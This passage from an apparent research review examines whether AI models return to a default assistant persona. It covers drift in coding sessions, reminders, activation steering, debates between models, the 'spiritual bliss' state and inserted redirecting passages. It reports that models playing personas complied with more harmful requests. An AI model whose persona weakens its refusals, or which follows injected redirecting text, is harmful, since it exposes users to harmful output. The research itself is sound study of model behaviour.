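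When a session gets too long, the software compacts it by replacing the older part with a summary. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of only −0.03. Compaction doesn't fully remove the push, however, because the summary keeps some of the session's content and new work soon adds more. The particular history mattered little, since shuffled text from the session or text from an unrelated session caused about as much drift.

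A short reminder had a much larger effect. It consisted of a statement that the model was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, followed by an example of a bare one-line command. The table lists the average scores for the four Anthropic models.

| Model | After filler | After the real session | After the session and a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 2.88 |
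| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 1.67 | 3.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | 3.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 2.77 |

The simplest explanation for these gains is that the models followed the reminder, which instructs them to disclaim preferences, and the judge scores that highly. Ding and colleagues describe the effect as restoring the assistant's manner, but a model that returned to its default should end up near its score after filler, and all four went past it. Opus 4.1 had no drift to reverse and still gained almost two points.

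The reminder also amounts to a push in the opposite direction, and its effect lasted. Sonnet 4.5 still scored 3 after 20 more exchanges of the "run the tests" kind, although its score after filler averaged only 1.47. If the usual default were an attractor, the score should have fallen back towards it once the reminder's influence faded. But the reminder stayed in the context, so its influence may not have faded.

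Some of the gain didn't depend on the reminder's description of the assistant. On Claude Sonnet 5, answers averaged 1.54 without the reminder and 2.91 with it. Exchanges with the same structure about unit conversion, note headings or numbered lists raised the average to between 1.90 and 2.16. Any brief, tidy exchange seems to make the next answer sound more like an assistant's.

The measured size of the drift depends on the judge. Sonnet 5's average gap across the 57 sessions was about 0.17 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, but 0.04 by the consensus of five judges. The judges agreed better on how the models rank by drift than on the size of the drift.

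Ding and colleagues also tried to undo the drift in Qwen 3 32B by steering it back along the Assistant Axis at one layer. The stream's position on the axis recovered, but the answers' score fell by 0.24. So restoring the position doesn't guarantee that the behaviour recovers. Steering several layers might have worked better, given what Lu and colleagues found with capping.

### When models talk to each other

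When two models talk without a human, each model's replies become the other's input. Ko and Geiping define attractor-like behaviour here as stable sets of behaviours that conversations settle into regardless of topic. Model-specific regions appeared in their debates between copies of the same model even when neither copy had a side to defend, so the debating roles alone don't explain these regions.

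They also paired different models, which gives each one a push away from its own region. For each pair, they compared the distance between the two final replies with the distance when each model debated a copy of itself:

contraction = 1 − (distance when paired) / (distance when each debates itself)

The average contraction over 17 pairs was 23.6%. It was 68% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, but slightly below zero for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. By another measure, GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67% of the way towards its partners' regions and Claude Haiku about 27%. Those percentages probably overstate the partners' influence, because the measure uses one reply from a self-debate as the starting point for both the model's movement and the distance to its partner. Random variation in that reply therefore raises the result.

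Haiku's resistance could come from a stronger pull towards its own region. It could also come from a habit that persists with any partner, such as Haiku's frequent comments on the conversation itself. Ko and Geiping kept the partners together until the last turn, but replacing a model's partner with a copy of that model halfway through would show whether it returns to its own region.

The best-known candidate for an attractor in conversations between models is the "spiritual bliss" state, which Anthropic described in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. According to Ko and Geiping's summary of the card, more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages with a tiny vocabulary. One explanation they cite is that each copy responds with a slightly more positive tone than its partner's, so a small bias grows with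 every turn.

A rate above 90% shows that conversations reliably reach this state, but not that they would return to it after an interruption. The state is also weak evidence that the default persona is an attractor, because exchanging symbols is not how a helpful assistant behaves. If the state is an attractor, it draws Claude away from its default persona.

### An attractor behind an identity document

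Some developers give an agent a long document about its identity and expect the document to keep the agent's behaviour steady. Vasilenko tested one such document, written mostly in Russian, which describes the priorities, memory and reasoning style of an agent called YAR. Paraphrases of the document produced similar average activations, so Vasilenko ran controls to find out why.

Structure explains only part of the similarity. Giving the documents about other agents the same headings, commands and length as YAR's reduced their average distance from the YAR versions from 0.0221 to 0.0182 at layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B. That is still far above the 0.0070 among the YAR versions. The clustering also held when Vasilenko used only the first 256 or 512 tokens, and in Gemma 2 9B.

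The most informative control used paraphrases of a document about a different agent, a financial analyst called Sigma. These paraphrases also clustered, with an average distance of 0.0084. Vasilenko concludes that models generally place paraphrases close together. YAR's cluster was slightly tighter, but its document was about four times as long, which may explain the difference.

In another test, the model read a scientific paper about YAR instead of the identity document. Its average activation was closer to the YAR cluster (at a distance of 0.268) than after an unrelated paper on protein folding (0.347), but still far outside it. Closeness to the cluster therefore partly reflects what a text is about, whether or not the model is acting as YAR.

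Vasilenko also turned the difference between YAR and the other agents into a steering vector. On five questions, weak steering raised a keyword-based score for YAR-like behaviour from 1.4 to 1.8 out of 5, compared with 2.0 when the model had the full document. Stronger steering lowered the score and eventually made the answers incoherent. These results tentatively link the cluster to behaviour. But Vasilenko didn't push the model out of the cluster while it was acting as YAR, so the experiment can't show whether it would return.

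### Could the text alone bring the persona back?

A model might return to its default persona even if that persona is not an attractor. Chat templates mark the start of each assistant turn, and training has taught the model to write as the assistant after that marker. The model uses the template, the system prompt and the conversation to produce every new token, so it can infer the character from that text each time. If the text that favours another character loses influence, the remaining text leads the model to write as the assistant again.

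Luz de Araujo and colleagues studied fading personas, the closest thing to a natural return to the default persona. They gave seven models eight fictional characters and ran each conversation for more than 100 rounds. At ten points, they gave the models personality questionnaires, questions about the character and harmful requests. The questionnaires showed the same fading as the answers. Models with a persona at first complied with more harmful requests than models without one, but this difference also shrank.

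The return happened even though the persona instruction stayed in the system prompt, which could suggest a strong pull. But the instruction also became a tiny part of the input, since the longest conversation for each model ran to between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens. These conversations fit within the models' limits, so the software had not cut the instruction off. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work that found models pay less attention to the system prompt as a conversation goes on, which is much like dilution in the residual stream.

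Personas also faded more when users asked for recipes and travel plans than when they interviewed the character about its life and tastes. The text-based account can explain this difference, since recipe requests suit an assistant and interviews suit the character, whereas a pull towards the default should act in both. It is harder for the text-based account to explain why personas faded at all in the interviews, but the loss of attention to the system prompt could be responsible.

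Ding and colleagues' results also fit this account. A single step of someone else's session can change a model's manner, and an unrelated session works about as well as the original. In all four Anthropic models, reminders also worked better in a recent message than in the system prompt. The differences were small, between 0.15 and 0.43 points, but they suggest that recent text influences the persona more than earlier text does. Researchers could measure the template's contribution by replacing only the template.

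A statistical pattern can also look like a pull when there is none. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured how far three models' predictions diverged from those of GPT-4.1 as a conversation went on. The divergence D levelled off instead of growing without limit. They then fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b · D(t)

A negative b means high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise. Dongre and colleagues interpret this as a restoring force with an equilibrium at −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, reminders of the user's goal lowered the estimated equilibrium from 20.4 to 17.6.

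Rolls of a die give the same pattern. After a 6, the next roll is 2.5 lower on average, and after a 1 it is 2.5 higher. The fitted slope is −1 and the "equilibrium" is 3.5, yet nothing pulls the die towards 3.5. Any quantity that fluctuates around a stable average has a negative slope, so this test can't distinguish an attractor from random variation between turns.

### Removing the push

The studies of personas and conversations differ in what they do with the push, and this limits what they can say about a return.

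| Study | What moves the model | What happens to the push | What the study observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | The user's messages | Stays in the context | Drift, and one return after helpful requests |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | A persona in the system prompt | Stays in the context | Gradual return towards the default |
| Dongre and colleagues | A long task or conflicting instructions | Stays, sometimes with reminders against it | Drift that levels off |
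| Ding and colleagues | Text from coding sessions | Stays, at least as a summary | Early drift that lasts |
| Ko and Geiping | Another model | Continues to the last turn | Clusters, and movement towards the partner |
| Vasilenko | Nothing | No push | Clusters |

In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) tested whether a model's text returns to its earlier content after a disruption, but did not test this for a persona. GPT-4o mini continued its own text for 30 steps. Partway through, Kaplanski inserted a passage designed to redirect the text, then checked whether the text left its original cluster of meanings and whether it was still outside that cluster at the end.

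The outcome depended on how much text the loop kept in context. When it kept only the latest 12,000 characters, the inserted passage had usually dropped out before the end, and 36% of runs with 400-token passages finished outside their original cluster. When the loop kept everything, about 50% did so with 400-token passages and 75% to 80% with 1,500-token passages. Text is therefore more likely to return to its original cluster once the inserted passage has left the context, as one would expect if the context determines where the text ends up.

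Some runs returned to their original cluster even with the whole inserted passage still in context. After the longest passages, about 96% of runs left their cluster at first, so roughly a fifth of all runs left and later returned. A weak attractor could explain these returns, but so could chance, since two runs from the same starting text ended in different clusters about 35% of the time even without an inserted passage.

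The same design would work for personas. Researchers could instruct a model to play several characters, delete the instructions and everything written in character, and continue each conversation with the same ordinary requests. If the context determines the persona, the model should return to its default in the first reply. In a harder test, they could delete only the instructions and keep the replies written in character. A steady return to the default from every character, at a similar rate and over several neutral turns, would be good evidence for an attractor.
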